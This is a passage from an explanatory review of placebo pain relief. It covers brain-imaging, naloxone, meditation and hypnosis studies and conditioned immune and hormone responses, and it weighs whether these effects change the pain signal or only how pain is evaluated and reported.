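The gap between patients' and observers' reports could mean that patients exaggerate, or that placebos change how people feel more than they change the body. Measurements of the body offer a partial check. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* reanalysed 26 of the trials in an earlier version of the Cochrane review. Placebos improved physical measurements by 0.22 standard deviations, but biochemical ones got slightly worse (by 0.17, in only six trials). Politeness is less likely to change a physical measurement than a pain rating, so biased reporting probably doesn't explain everything. However, Cochrane found larger effects on observers' measurements when these required the patient's cooperation.

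### Why effects are larger in the laboratory

Zunhammer, Bingel and colleagues (2018), in *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature*, pooled data from 603 healthy people in 20 brain-imaging experiments. Placebos reduced their pain ratings by 0.66 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on pain in the Cochrane review.

In most of these experiments, researchers trained volunteers by secretly weakening the stimuli, which is rarely done in clinical trials. Volunteers also usually believe they are getting a real painkiller, whereas patients in a drug trial know they may get a placebo. Cochrane found larger effects in trials where patients were not told about the placebo and in trials designed to study placebo effects.

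Doubts about a treatment may considerably weaken its placebo effect. *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?* describes a trial of manual therapy in which patients who realized their treatment was a sham rated their pain almost 20 points higher than those who did not. Realizing this may have taken away the placebo effect, or they may have guessed correctly because their pain hadn't improved.

The units could also explain part of the difference between laboratory and clinical results. Patients differ widely in how much pain they have, while volunteers all receive similar stimuli. A 6-point reduction is an SMD of 0.3 if the standard deviation is 20 points and 0.6 if it is 10, so a larger standardized effect does not always mean more relief.

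### Placebos without deception

Doctors can't ethically tell patients that an inert pill is a painkiller, but they can offer an open-label placebo, which patients know contains no active ingredient. *A systematic review and meta analysis of open label placebo effects* (Borg, Gedin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical trial, in which people with chronic back pain took 42 cellulose capsules over three weeks. The researchers first told them that placebo effects are powerful and that the body can respond automatically, like Pavlov's dogs salivating at a bell. They added that a positive attitude would help but wasn't necessary, as long as people took the pills faithfully. So patients who take open-label placebos still expect relief, even though nobody has deceived them.

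Early meta-analyses of open-label placebos reported large benefits for patients. Ernst (2021), in *a meta analysis of open label placebos in clinical trials*, predicted that the effect would shrink with better research and might vanish. Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, pooled 60 trials with 4,648 people and found a smaller effect for patients, with an SMD of 0.47 compared with 0.88 and 0.72 in earlier reviews (positive values favour the placebo). The overall SMD was 0.35. It was 0.39 for self-reported outcomes and 0.09 for objective measures, and the latter was not significantly different from zero.

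Nobody in these trials is blind to their treatment, which is the main difficulty. The standard checklist for bias would have put every trial that relied on self-report in the worst category, so Fendel and colleagues relaxed that rule. Even then, only two of the 60 trials had a low risk of bias.

In seven comparisons, the control group received the same inert treatment as the open-label group, but with a technical explanation that gave them no reason to expect a benefit. The effect was still 0.50, so disappointment at getting no treatment can't fully explain it. But people who have just heard that placebos are powerful may still feel they ought to report an improvement, so we cannot tell from these trials whether an open-label placebo changes symptoms or only how people report them.

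### Looking for the change in the brain

Brain imaging can measure placebo effects without relying on pain ratings. The Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) tracks pain from harmful stimulation, so it should fall if a placebo weakens the incoming signal. It fell by only 0.08 standard deviations in the 20 pooled experiments, and by only 0.22 even in people who reported clear relief. Zunhammer and colleagues concluded that placebos affect pain largely without changing nociception.

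A second analysis of the same 603 people led to a more mixed conclusion. In *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues (2021) examined the whole brain, because the NPS covers only about a tenth of it. They found small reductions in activity in the insula and the cerebellum, and signs of a reduction in a part of the thalamus that receives signals from the spinal cord. People with more relief had larger reductions in several of these regions. The researchers think altered nociception contributes to placebo relief but probably doesn't fully explain it.

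The search for *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* ended in May 2015, so the data were also getting old. The experiments had used many different methods, which could have hidden an effect that occurs in only some of them. A single large experiment could avoid that problem.

### One experiment with 392 people

Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Bogdan Petre and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, scanning 392 people from a Colorado twin registry. Each person had the same inert cream on different fingers but believed that the cream on some fingers was a painkiller called Prodicaine.

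In the first step of the training, the researchers placed a heating probe on each finger without turning it on, and showed ratings that supposedly came from earlier participants, which were high for the control finger and low for the Prodicaine finger. They then applied real heat and said it was the same on both fingers, although it was 3.5 °C cooler on the Prodicaine finger.

In the scanner, the researchers applied the same heat, between 46.5 and 47.5 °C, to fingers treated with each cream. They also pressed hard on other treated fingers, although the training had never involved pressure. Pain ratings were lower with Prodicaine than with the other cream, by about 30% for heat (*d* = 0.53) and 28% for pressure (*d* = 0.34). The participants had apparently learned that Prodicaine relieved pain in general.

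The NPS responded strongly to both kinds of pain, but the placebo did not reduce its response. A non-significant result alone cannot show how strongly the data favour no effect, so the researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data favoured no effect on the NPS over some effect by 23 to 1 for heat and 28 to 1 for pressure. The experiment could still have missed an effect as small as the pooled 0.08, because it was likely to detect only effects of about 0.15 or more.

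The NPS was sensitive enough to detect a 1 °C drop in temperature, which reduced it by 0.25 standard deviations and pain ratings by 0.41. The placebo reduced ratings by 0.36 standard deviations. If it had acted like a drop in temperature, the NPS should have fallen by about 0.22 (0.25 × 0.36 ÷ 0.41). It fell by 0.03, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.04. So most of the relief from heat pain did not come from a change that resembled weaker heat.

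Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also examined seven regions linked to nociception, including the PAG and parts of the thalamus and insula. The placebo didn't reduce the response to heat or pressure in any of them. During pressure, activity in six of the seven increased. This may be because these regions signal surprise when pain is worse than expected. Or fear of pain may normally cause some stress-induced analgesia, which is lost when a cream reassures people.

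The placebo did change other brain activity. It reduced a second pattern, called SIIPS, during both heat (*d* = 0.19) and pressure (*d* = 0.15). SIIPS predicts the part of pain ratings that neither stimulus strength nor the NPS explains. The placebo also increased activity in prefrontal regions involved in value and decisions, and, during pressure, in the nucleus accumbens, which is important for motivation. These changes suggest that the placebo acted on the evaluation of pain. But they are much smaller than the change in ratings, so they don't account for all of the relief either.

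However, people who reported more relief also tended to have larger falls in the NPS, which is some evidence that the placebo reduced nociception in strong responders. The correlation could also arise because one finger is less sensitive than another. If the less sensitive finger gets the Prodicaine, both the rating and the NPS will be lower, even if the placebo does nothing. The researchers varied which finger got which cream, so these differences cancel out in the average, but they still produce a correlation across people. The fall of 0.22 among responders in the pooled data could have the same cause.

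Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues see a good reason for the brain to leave early pain signals mostly unchanged. If an expectation could suppress them, the brain would lose the errors it needs to correct the expectation. This resembles the worry about Byrnes's model that a false belief might alter its own ground truth. If the signal arrives in full and only its evaluation changes, the brain can still correct the belief.

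### The conflict with animal experiments

Experiments in mice and people suggest, by contrast, that placebos can weaken pain signals in the spinal cord. Placebo relief in Livrizzi's mice depended on opioids in the periaqueductal gray (PAG), a brain region that can suppress signals in the spinal cord. Eippert's small study of people found a weaker spinal cord response under placebo.

However, the rodent evidence comes mainly from behaviour, opioid release and brain activity, not from recordings of the signals that leave the spinal cord. Even if those signals are unchanged, a mouse may react less because its movements are suppressed or because the pain bothers it less. Opioids also act in the forebrain, so pain relief that naloxone blocks need not begin in the spinal cord.

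The human and animal studies also differ in how subjects learn to expect relief. Rodents can learn this only through experience, and some of these mice had repeatedly received morphine, while people can also learn it from words. If experience affects earlier stages of pain than words do, the human and animal results might both be right.

### Does conditioning reach deeper than words?

Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo*, tested this idea with 409 people from 16 of the 20 pooled experiments. In five experiments, the researchers only told volunteers to expect relief, while in the other 11 they also used conditioning.

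Pain fell by 12.2 points on a 100-point scale with words and conditioning, and by 9.2 with words alone. These results came from different experiments, with different volunteers and kinds of pain. Adjusting for age, sex, pain without the placebo and differences between studies reduced the gap to 1.34 points (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 2.93). That gap is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which is a test for a difference in one direction only.

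Activity in the middle and rear insula and in the cortex that maps touch fell more in the experiments with conditioning. The NPS also correlated more strongly with relief in those experiments (−0.19, compared with −0.10 for words alone). Spisak and colleagues take this as a sign that conditioning has a stronger effect on nociception. But the difference between the correlations is weak evidence, since a two-tailed test would give a *p* value of about 0.07.

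The type of placebo could also explain it. Four of the five experiments with words alone used an infusion or a nasal spray, while most of those with conditioning used a cream. Experimenters usually compare a cream with a control cream on another patch of skin, so a chance difference in sensitivity between the patches can make the NPS and the ratings fall together. With an infusion, they can test the same patch twice.

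Two other results count against the idea. Botvinik-Nezer's volunteers had both words and conditioning, but their NPS did not change on average. In Amanzio and Benedetti's experiment, naloxone blocked relief that came from words alone, so the brain's opioids can be involved without conditioning. None of the 16 experiments used conditioning without words, which would be the closest match to the animal experiments.

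### What a decisive experiment would measure

The human evidence favours a change in how people evaluate or report pain over a large change in the incoming signal, but fMRI measures nerve activity only indirectly and can miss small groups of cells in the brainstem. The NPS is a pattern of activity across the brain, so it does not directly measure what the spinal cord sends to the hypothalamus and brainstem, the circuits that matter most in Byrnes's model. The pain in Botvinik-Nezer's experiment was also mild, and stronger pain might engage the descending pathway more.

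A better test would measure several stages in the same people. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to receive verbal suggestion, conditioning, both or neither, and record the spinal cord's response to heat along with the NPS and pain ratings. They would identify strong responders in one session and test them in another, on different skin. Some trials would use a lower temperature to show how much each measure falls when the signal is weaker. Half the volunteers would receive naloxone. In animals, researchers could record directly from the spinal neurons that carry pain signals to the brain.

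The volunteers would also need a chance to learn from the pain, for example by choosing between two buttons, one of which brings more heat. If a placebo weakens the incoming signal, the spinal response should fall, and naloxone should restore it if opioids are responsible. If the placebo makes the same signal feel less bad, the spinal response should stay the same, but people should be slower to learn to avoid the hotter button. If the placebo changes only their ratings, they should learn to avoid that button as quickly as they would without a placebo.

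## Pain relief from meditation and hypnosis

A placebo relieves pain by changing what people believe about a treatment. In mindfulness meditation and hypnosis, people direct their own attention or imagination while the pain continues, with no need for an inert cream or pill. Researchers have tested both practices with naloxone and brain scans, and some results differ from those for placebos.

### What participants do

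In a typical meditation experiment, people who have never meditated attend four 20-minute lessons. In *Disentangling self from pain*, Riegner, Posey and colleagues (2023) taught volunteers to focus on the changing sensations of the breath, notice thoughts and feelings without judging them, and return to the breath whenever their attention wandered. The volunteers later meditated while a probe repeatedly heated one calf to 49 °C.

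Hypnosis generally has three phases, which *A Mind–Body Approach to Pediatric Pain Management* calls induction, suggestion and emergence. The hypnotist first asks the person to relax and imagine a calm place, then describes a change in what the person feels. For example, *Hypnotic relaxation results in elevated thresholds of sensory detection* mentions a glove of numbness that slides over the painful limb. Finally, the person leaves the imagined scene and returns to normal alertness.

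Meditators practise attending to whatever they feel, and a hypnotic suggestion asks people to experience a specific change, so both involve more than expecting a treatment to work. But expectation is hard to remove from either. Case, Adler-Neal and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Expectations and Endogenous Opioids in Mindfulness-Based Relief*, found that volunteers expected much more relief from meditation than from listening to a book, even before they knew which they would do. Hypnotic suggestions are even closer to placebo instructions, because they also describe the relief in advance. They can work without an induction, according to *Complex Role of Hypnotizability in the Cognitive Control of Pain*, so a hypnotic state may not be essential.

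In many of these experiments, participants rate both how intense the pain is and how unpleasant it is, much as a listener could rate how loud a radio is and how annoying it is. If unpleasantness falls while intensity stays the same, the evaluation of the pain has probably changed more than the signal. But *Pain and the emotional brain* points out that the two ratings usually rise and fall together, which makes them difficult to separate. In the imaging studies that *Altered Neural Activity Associated with Mindfulness during Nociception* reviews, people who practised mindfulness reported lower unpleasantness more consistently than lower intensity.

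### Does naloxone block the relief?

Fadel Zeidan's team tested this in 2016 (Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, *Mindfulness Meditation Provides Opioid-Free Pain Relief, Study Finds*, 2016). The 78 healthy volunteers either had the four meditation lessons or spent the same time listening to a recording of an eighteenth-century book on natural history. During the test, the meditation group meditated and the other group rested with their eyes closed. Half of each group received naloxone and the other half saline.

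Case and colleagues reanalysed the data and reported that the meditators' ratings of pain intensity fell by 21% with saline and 24% with naloxone, while their ratings of unpleasantness fell by 36% and 33%. Naloxone therefore made no detectable difference to the relief. Both ratings rose in the people who rested.

Haggai Sharon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They exposed 15 experienced meditators to painful cold and found that naloxone, an opioid blocker, reversed the pain relief from meditation. Natural Health Research's *Mindfulness meditation mitigates pain through endogenous opioid pathways* describes this as the first evidence of such a reversal.

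The two experiments differed in the volunteers' experience, the type of pain and the number of people tested. A later experiment counts against the idea that years of practice teach the brain to release opioids while four lessons cannot. May and colleagues (2018) gave electric shocks to 32 experienced meditators, and *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief* reports that naloxone increased their relief. Pain intensity fell from 6.86 to 6.41 with saline and from 6.73 to 5.53 with naloxone. The type of pain or the style of meditation could still explain the conflicting results, or Sharon's result could be a chance finding in a small sample.

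Zeidan and his colleagues also compared mindfulness with a sham version of it in *Attention to breath sensations does not engage endogenous opioids to reduce pain* (2020). Nineteen people learned mindfulness and 20 learned the sham, and each person had one test with naloxone and another with saline. Mindfulness reduced the unpleasantness of pain but not its intensity, and naloxone did not block this relief. The sham also reduced unpleasantness, but naloxone reversed its effect, which suggests that the dose was high enough to block opioid relief.

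The contrast between mindfulness and sham meditation did not appear in patients. *The role of endogenous opioids in mindfulness and sham mindfulness-meditation* describes a trial in 59 people with chronic low back pain, whose pain the researchers provoked by raising a straightened leg. Both mindfulness and the sham reduced this pain, whether participants received naloxone or saline. So pain relief that persists under naloxone isn't unique to genuine mindfulness.

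*Self-regulated analgesia in males but not females is mediated by endogenous opioids* (Dean, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) combined the heat-pain ratings of the 98 participants in these two trials. Naloxone inhibited the relief in men but not in women. If that is right, Zeidan's 2016 experiment could have missed an opioid effect, because half its participants were women and each group had only about ten men. But the researchers designed both trials to test whether opioids were involved, not whether the sexes differed. The main result also combines genuine and sham meditation, so a new trial should test the difference between men and women separately for each.

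### What a negative naloxone result means

If meditation relieves pain just as well when naloxone blocks the opioid receptors, the relief does not need those receptors. But with 20 people in each meditation group, Zeidan's experiment had a good chance of detecting only a large difference in relief, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Opioids could have contributed a smaller part of the relief that the experiment missed.

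It is also possible that opioids normally contribute to the relief and another process takes over when naloxone blocks them. The reanalysis by Case and colleagues provides weak evidence for this. Among meditators given naloxone, those who expected more relief had much larger falls in pain intensity (the correlation between expected relief and the change in pain was −0.76). Among those given saline, the correlation was only −0.22. The average relief was similar in both groups, so expectation may have mattered more when opioids were blocked. However, each correlation comes from 20 people. In the naloxone group, people who expected more relief from the audiobook also got more relief from meditation, which looks more like an effect of general optimism than of a belief about meditation.

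If naloxone does not block the relief, the descending pathway could still be involved, because the brainstem can also reduce pain with noradrenaline and perhaps cannabinoids. Naloxone would also have no effect if volunteers gave lower ratings only because they thought meditation ought to help. The negative result makes meditation look different from a placebo, but biased reporting would produce the same result, so other evidence is needed to tell whether the relief was real.

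### A fair comparison for meditation

Volunteers know whether they are meditating, and in Zeidan's 2016 experiment the researchers had also told them that the study was about meditation and the body's natural opiates. After spending four days learning to meditate, a volunteer may feel that a high pain rating would be a failure, a worry that those who listened to a dull book don't have.

Sham meditation is a better control. As Dean and colleagues describe it, an instructor tells people they are learning mindfulness, has them sit upright with their eyes closed, and every two or three minutes asks them to take a deep breath "as we sit here in meditation". The instructor never tells them to attend to the breath or to stop judging what they feel.

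But sitting quietly and breathing deeply may itself relieve pain. Adler-Neal and colleagues note that people report less pain during sham meditation when they breathe more slowly, which suggests that relaxation is involved. Some participants may also start to follow their breath without instruction. Both effects would make a comparison with the sham underestimate the benefit of mindfulness. In the back pain trial, mindfulness still reduced pain more than the sham did, so the instructions about attention and judgement probably contribute to the relief. Those who learned mindfulness also reported less pain from the leg raise when they were not meditating.

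### Mindfulness and placebo in the scanner

Riegner, Zeidan and their colleagues used brain scans to look for a change that does not depend on pain ratings. They combined two trials, with 115 healthy people in total, according to *Mindfulness Meditation and Placebo Modulate Different Brain Patterns To Reduce Pain* from NCCIH, the US agency that funded the work. Of these people, 37 learned mindfulness, 20 learned the sham, 19 received a placebo cream and 39 listened to a book. All of them then had painful heat applied to the leg during a scan.

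Mindfulness reduced both the NPS and a separate pattern linked to the negative emotions of pain. No other condition significantly changed either pattern. The cream, unlike mindfulness, reduced SIIPS, the pattern that predicts pain beyond what the NPS explains. Ratings of pain intensity and unpleasantness fell most with mindfulness.

The result for the cream agrees with *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, in which a placebo left the NPS unchanged in a much larger sample. The result for mindfulness is more surprising, because it suggests that attending to the breath can weaken the brain's response to harmful heat at an earlier stage than a placebo usually does. But the placebo group was small, and the two trials measured brain activity differently. *Mindfulness-Meditation effects on fMRI Pain Signatures of Nociception, Negative Affect, and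 Placebo*, by Riegner, Dean and colleagues, reports that one trial measured blood oxygen and the other blood flow, and that only the second tested the cream. Meditation can also slow breathing, which affects blood flow in the brain.

A trial of an eight-week mindfulness course gives more reason for caution. *Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training* compared the course with a health programme of the same length and with a waiting list, using data from 91 people. The NPS fell more after the mindfulness course than after the health programme (*d* = −0.43), but the difference was only just significant, and people in the two programmes reported almost the same changes in pain. Thirty long-term meditators found the heat far less unpleasant than beginners did (*d* = −1.05) but had a similar NPS response.

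In one comparison the NPS fell without an extra reduction in pain, and in the other people reported less pain though their NPS was no lower. The long-term meditators had chosen to meditate, so they may have differed from other people before they began. Even so, these results make it unlikely that a weaker nociceptive response explains all the relief.

### Separating the sensation from the self

Riegner and colleagues proposed in 2023 that meditation relieves pain by changing how people relate the sensation to themselves. The thalamus, deep in the brain, passes sensory signals to the cortex. The precuneus, on the inner surface of the cortex towards the back, is part of the default mode network, a set of regions active when people think about themselves. If activity in the thalamus and precuneus becomes less closely linked, a meditator might still feel heat but be less likely to think "this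 is happening to me, and it is bad".

Researchers applied painful heat to 20 people who had learned mindfulness and 20 who had listened to a book, and scanned their brains. Meditation reduced pain intensity by 32% and unpleasantness by 33%. During the heat, the link between the thalamus and precuneus weakened most in the meditators who had the most relief.

The psychological interpretation goes well beyond this correlation in 20 people. The link between the thalamus and the primary visual cortex, which has no obvious role in thinking about oneself, weakened in the same way. The team also found that relief came with a weaker link between the thalamus and the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. They had predicted a stronger link because they thought this region closed a gate in the thalamus. They correctly predicted that people with more relief would have a weaker link between the thalamus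 and the part of the cortex that maps touch on the leg.

Meditation thus seems to act mainly on how the brain evaluates pain, though there is some evidence that it also reduces the pain signal inside the brain. Even a gate in the thalamus would matter less to Byrnes's model than one in the spinal cord, because the hardwired circuits in the brainstem could still detect the harm.

### Changing unpleasantness by suggestion

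*Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain* describes an experiment in which Pierre Rainville and colleagues (1997) used hypnosis to change how unpleasant pain felt. Eight highly suggestible people had PET scans while feeling painful heat. The researchers hypnotized them and suggested that the heat was either more or less unpleasant. Ratings of unpleasantness changed as suggested, and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex changed with them. Activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which registers where and how strongly something touches the body, did not follow the suggestions. Hypnosis without a suggestion about pain had little effect on the brain's response.

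This is some of the clearest evidence that the brain can change how unpleasant a pain is without changing how strong it is, but it comes from very few people, all selected because they respond well to hypnosis. Other suggestions may affect more of the brain. In *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation*, suggestions of more or less pain changed how the thalamus, somatosensory cortex, insula and cingulate responded to electric shocks.

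Those suggestions may not have reduced the incoming signal. *Hypnoanalgesia and the study of pain experience* describes an experiment in which hypnotic suggestion produced pain with no harmful stimulus, and activity rose in many of the same regions. The cortex can evidently produce such activity by itself, so a change there does not show that anything changed in the spinal cord.

Early naloxone tests don't settle whether hypnosis relieves pain through opioids. Avram Goldstein and Ernest Hilgard reported in 1975 that naloxone did not change hypnotic pain relief. In 1978 J. B. Stephenson reported that it reversed the relief, and a year later Frid and Singer found that it partly reversed the relief under stress. Stress releases opioids even without hypnosis, so naloxone may have blocked stress-induced pain relief in Frid and Singer's experiment. Later summaries disagree. *The neural mechanisms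 of mindfulness-based pain relief* counts hypnosis among the methods that depend partly on opioids, while NEJM lists it among those that naloxone does not block.

### Who benefits from hypnosis?

*The effectiveness of hypnosis for pain relief* (Thompson et al., 2019) pooled 85 experiments, most of them in the laboratory. When the hypnotist directly suggested pain relief, pain fell by 42% in highly suggestible people and by 29% in moderately suggestible people. People with low suggestibility benefited little.

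We would expect this pattern if suggestions really change pain, but also if some people are more willing to go along with them. Tests of suggestibility measure how readily people respond to a hypnotist's suggestions, for example that an arm is growing heavy. Someone who lowers an arm to be cooperative may report less pain for the same reason.

The benefits for patients are smaller. Yim and Derbyshire (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Hypnosis for Clinical Pain Relief*, pooled 57 studies with 4,572 participants and found an SMD of −0.33 against controls who received no active treatment. That is only slightly larger than the −0.28 that Cochrane found for placebos against no treatment, so much of the benefit could come from expectation, attention from a therapist or biased reporting. *Adjunctive use of hypnosis for clinical pain* supports this suspicion, finding that adding hypnosis to usual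 care had no effect on chronic pain when the control group received similar time and attention. The review also found no consistent relation between suggestibility and relief, although few of its trials reported both.

Rainville's experiment indicates that hypnosis acts at the evaluation stage, at least when the suggestion is about unpleasantness and the person is highly suggestible. For most patients, it is still quite possible that hypnosis changes only what they report. Measuring how quickly hypnotised volunteers learn to avoid the hotter of two buttons, as in the experiment proposed for placebos, would help distinguish these possibilities.

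## Conditioned placebo responses in immunity and hormones

Researchers can study learned responses without relying on what people report by measuring immune cells and hormones. This is useful because a volunteer can lower a pain rating to please an experimenter but cannot decide to make fewer antibodies. Most of these experiments use conditioning, usually by pairing a drug with a new taste.

### Saccharin and antibodies

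The idea that immune responses can be conditioned is about a century old. *The efferent pathway hypothesis* describes experiments from around 1926 in which Metalnikov and Chorine scratched or warmed the skin of guinea pigs and rabbits while provoking an immune response in the abdomen. After enough repetitions, the scratch or the heat alone changed the mix of white blood cells there.

Robert Ader and Nicholas Cohen revived the subject with *Behaviorally conditioned immunosuppression* (1975). They gave rats saccharin to drink and then injected cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses the immune system and makes rats ill. Three days later they injected sheep red blood cells, which a rat's immune system treats as foreign. They gave some of the conditioned rats saccharin again at the same time or soon afterwards. Six days after receiving the sheep cells, these rats had fewer antibodies against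 them than rats given a placebo.

Two of the other groups rule out simpler explanations. Rats that had not learned to link saccharin with cyclophosphamide made plenty of antibodies, so saccharin does not suppress immunity by itself. Conditioned rats that never tasted saccharin again also made plenty, so the first dose of the drug was no longer acting. Conditioned rats that got a second dose had no detectable antibodies.

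Stress is harder to exclude. The rats had learned that saccharin comes before illness, so tasting it again may have released stress hormones, which can also suppress immunity. Researchers could test this by training other rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill but isn't an immunosuppressant. If stress were the cause, saccharin should reduce their antibodies too.

*Conditional Immunomodulation Following Training With Cyclophosphamide* (MacQueen and Siegel, 1989) found the opposite effect in five experiments with the same drug. The rats learned to avoid saccharin, but its taste protected them from the drug's effect on antibodies. Noise with flashing lights also protected them. The body can evidently learn to counteract a drug as well as imitate it, and similar learning contributes to morphine tolerance. *Differential gene expression during recall of behaviorally conditioned immune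 enhancement in rats* (2025) reports that many groups have replicated conditioned suppression, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. The direction of the conditioned effect, however, may depend on the drug and the procedure.

### Cyclosporine in volunteers and patients

Later researchers often used cyclosporine, which doctors prescribe to prevent transplant rejection. It blocks calcineurin, an enzyme that T cells (white blood cells that direct much of the immune response) need to become active. In *Calcineurin inhibition in splenocytes induced by pavlovian conditioning*, rats learned to associate saccharin with the drug, and saccharin alone then reduced calcineurin activity in their spleen cells. This effect matches the drug's chemical action, so general stress is a less likely explanation.

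Goebel and colleagues (2002) tried the method in healthy volunteers, who took cyclosporine four times over three days, each time with a distinctively flavoured drink. A week later they had the same drink with placebo capsules. Their blood cells then multiplied less and released less interleukin-2 (IL-2) and interferon-gamma, two proteins that T cells use as signals. These tests measure how blood cells react in the laboratory, not whether a person is more likely to catch an infection or keep a transplant.

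*Placebo Effects on the Immune Response in Humans* found that four reminders (drinks with placebo capsules) reduced IL-2 in conditioned volunteers, but one did not. Expectation alone had no effect on IL-2 in unconditioned volunteers who were told they might be taking cyclosporine, although the groups were small.

Kirchhof, Petrakova and colleagues (2018), in *Learned immunosuppressive placebo responses in renal transplant patients*, tested 30 kidney transplant patients who were already taking immunosuppressants. During training, the patients took their medication with a new-tasting drink. When they had the drink again later, their T cells multiplied less than at baseline, when they were on routine medication alone.

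The effect size, a partial eta squared of 0.34, is large by the usual standards. But this measure leaves out stable differences between patients, so it isn't comparable with the *d* values reported for placebo pain relief. A bigger problem is that Kirchhof and colleagues compared the patients with their own baseline and not with an unconditioned group, so the effect may have another explanation, such as patients taking their medication more punctually during the study. The researchers hope that conditioning will allow lower doses, but they did not test whether a lower dose would protect the kidney.

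### Extinction and reminders

A learned response should fade if the cue keeps arriving without the drug. According to PHC Primary Care's *Do not try this approach in your practice*, a blog post by clinicians, immune suppression in one group of volunteers lasted through 14 drinks without cyclosporine. Pain relief in Chen's mice, tested on a hot floor, was much briefer. This may be because a mouse feels the heat at once, whereas the brain probably gets slower and vaguer information about T cell activity.

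Taste avoidance and immune suppression can also fade separately. Rats that had encountered saccharin or cyclosporine before training lost their avoidance of the taste sooner than usual, but their learned suppression of IL-2 and interferon-gamma was unaffected. This fits Byrnes's proposal that the brain has a separate predictor for each hardwired response.

Giving a small dose of the drug with the cue can delay extinction. *Sustained learned immunosuppression could not prevent local allergic ear swelling* (2025) tested this in rats with a skin allergy. Saccharin with a quarter of the usual drug dose kept IL-2 low, but the rats' ears still swelled. A learned change in immune cells can therefore be measurable but too weak to treat the disease.

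### From the insula to the spleen

The insula, a part of the cortex folded inside the side of the brain, receives information about both taste and the state of the internal organs. That makes it a likely place for a taste to become linked with a drug's effects. In 2005 Gustavo Pacheco-López and colleagues destroyed small brain regions in rats to find out which ones conditioned immune suppression requires. The rats needed the insula both to learn the response and to produce it. They needed the amygdala only to learn it, and part of the hypothalamus only to produce it.

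The signal can then leave the brain through sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for action. These nerves also run to the spleen, where they release noradrenaline. *Applications and limitations of behaviorally conditioned immunopharmacological responses* cites rat experiments by Exton and colleagues in which conditioned suppression depended on the spleen's nerves and on receptors for noradrenaline. But these nerves were not necessary for conditioned suppression of a skin allergy, so there must be at least one other route.

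Tamar Koren and colleagues (2021) asked whether the insula stores information about a past immune response. They gave mice colitis, an inflammation of the colon, and labelled the insular neurons active during it. When they later reactivated these neurons artificially, signs of inflammation returned. *Immunoception*, a review by the same group, reports that activating the insula in general did not have this effect. According to *Role of stress and early-life stress*, the labelled neurons project to brainstem regions that control the internal organs, and inhibiting the insula during colitis reduced the inflammation.

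This is strong evidence that activity in the cortex can cause inflammation. It is less clear that the neurons hold a memory of the immune response itself, because some may instead have responded to pain or nausea during the colitis. Artificial stimulation may also activate the neurons more strongly than a real cue would.

A learned prediction could create its own confirmation. If the insula predicts inflammation and the prediction inflames the colon, the brain will receive accurate signals of inflammation that the prediction itself caused. The extinction of conditioned suppression suggests that such loops usually weaken over time, though nobody has shown this for Koren's mice.

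### Stated belief against learned association

People conditioned to respond to a treatment usually also expect it to work. Benedetti and colleagues (2003) separated conditioning from expectation by training people with a drug and then telling some of them to expect the opposite effect.

The researchers first tested how long 60 volunteers could bear pain from a tourniquet. An injection of salt water increased tolerance when the researchers called it a powerful painkiller, and reduced tolerance when they said it would make the pain worse. Other volunteers received the painkiller ketorolac on two days and salt water on the next. Those who thought the salt water was ketorolac got more relief than words alone had produced. Those who thought it would increase pain got no relief and bore the pain for less time than they had without treatment.

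For the hormone tests, the researchers recruited another 95 volunteers and used sumatriptan, a migraine drug that raises growth hormone and lowers cortisol. Some volunteers received it on two days and salt water on the third. Others received only salt water. In each group, the researchers told some people that the hormone would rise and others that it would fall, then took blood samples for 75 minutes.

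| Outcome | Words alone | Drug training, then matching words | Drug training, then opposite words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain tolerance | Changed as suggested | Rose | Fell |
| Growth hormone | No change | Rose | Rose |
| Cortisol | No change | Fell | Fell |

Telling people to expect the opposite effect reversed their pain response but not their hormone response, which still matched the drug's earlier effect. This suggests that conditioning does not work only by changing what people consciously expect.

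Benedetti and colleagues also studied ten people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in their brains to improve their movement. When the researchers said they were turning the stimulation off but left it on, the patients' hands moved more slowly. A false promise of stronger stimulation made no difference, so this part of the study shows only that a negative suggestion can make movement worse.

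The hormone groups had only 9 to 11 people each, and the researchers did not ask participants what they expected. No group received sumatriptan without the usual injection routine, so two days of the drug might have changed how the body reacts to any injection. Most people also don't know what a rise in growth hormone feels like, so participants may have accepted what they were told without forming an expectation that could affect the body.

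That last point may explain an apparent conflict with the same group's nocebo research, in which a warning about pain raised cortisol. In Byrnes's terms, the warning predicted harm, which the hypothalamus innately responds to, whereas "your cortisol will rise" doesn't predict harm. Conditioning doesn't require understanding, because the drug's own effects train the predictor.

Expectation can affect hormones as well as conscious functions such as pain. *The Placebo Effect in Medicine and Clinical Practice* (2025) points out that a false calorie label on a milkshake changed people's levels of ghrelin, a hunger hormone. This result does not fit the division Benedetti's team proposed, in which expectation controls conscious functions and conditioning controls unconscious ones such as hormones.

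In *Cognitive Factors Mediate Placebo Responses in Patients with House Dust Mite Allergy*, some patients took an antihistamine with a distinctive drink, while others went through sham conditioning. Both groups later had smaller allergic skin swellings and milder symptoms, with no significant difference between them. The researchers concluded that expectation was mainly responsible. So beliefs can sometimes change a bodily reaction, perhaps when they concern something the brain already has a way to regulate.

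### Faces that look infectious

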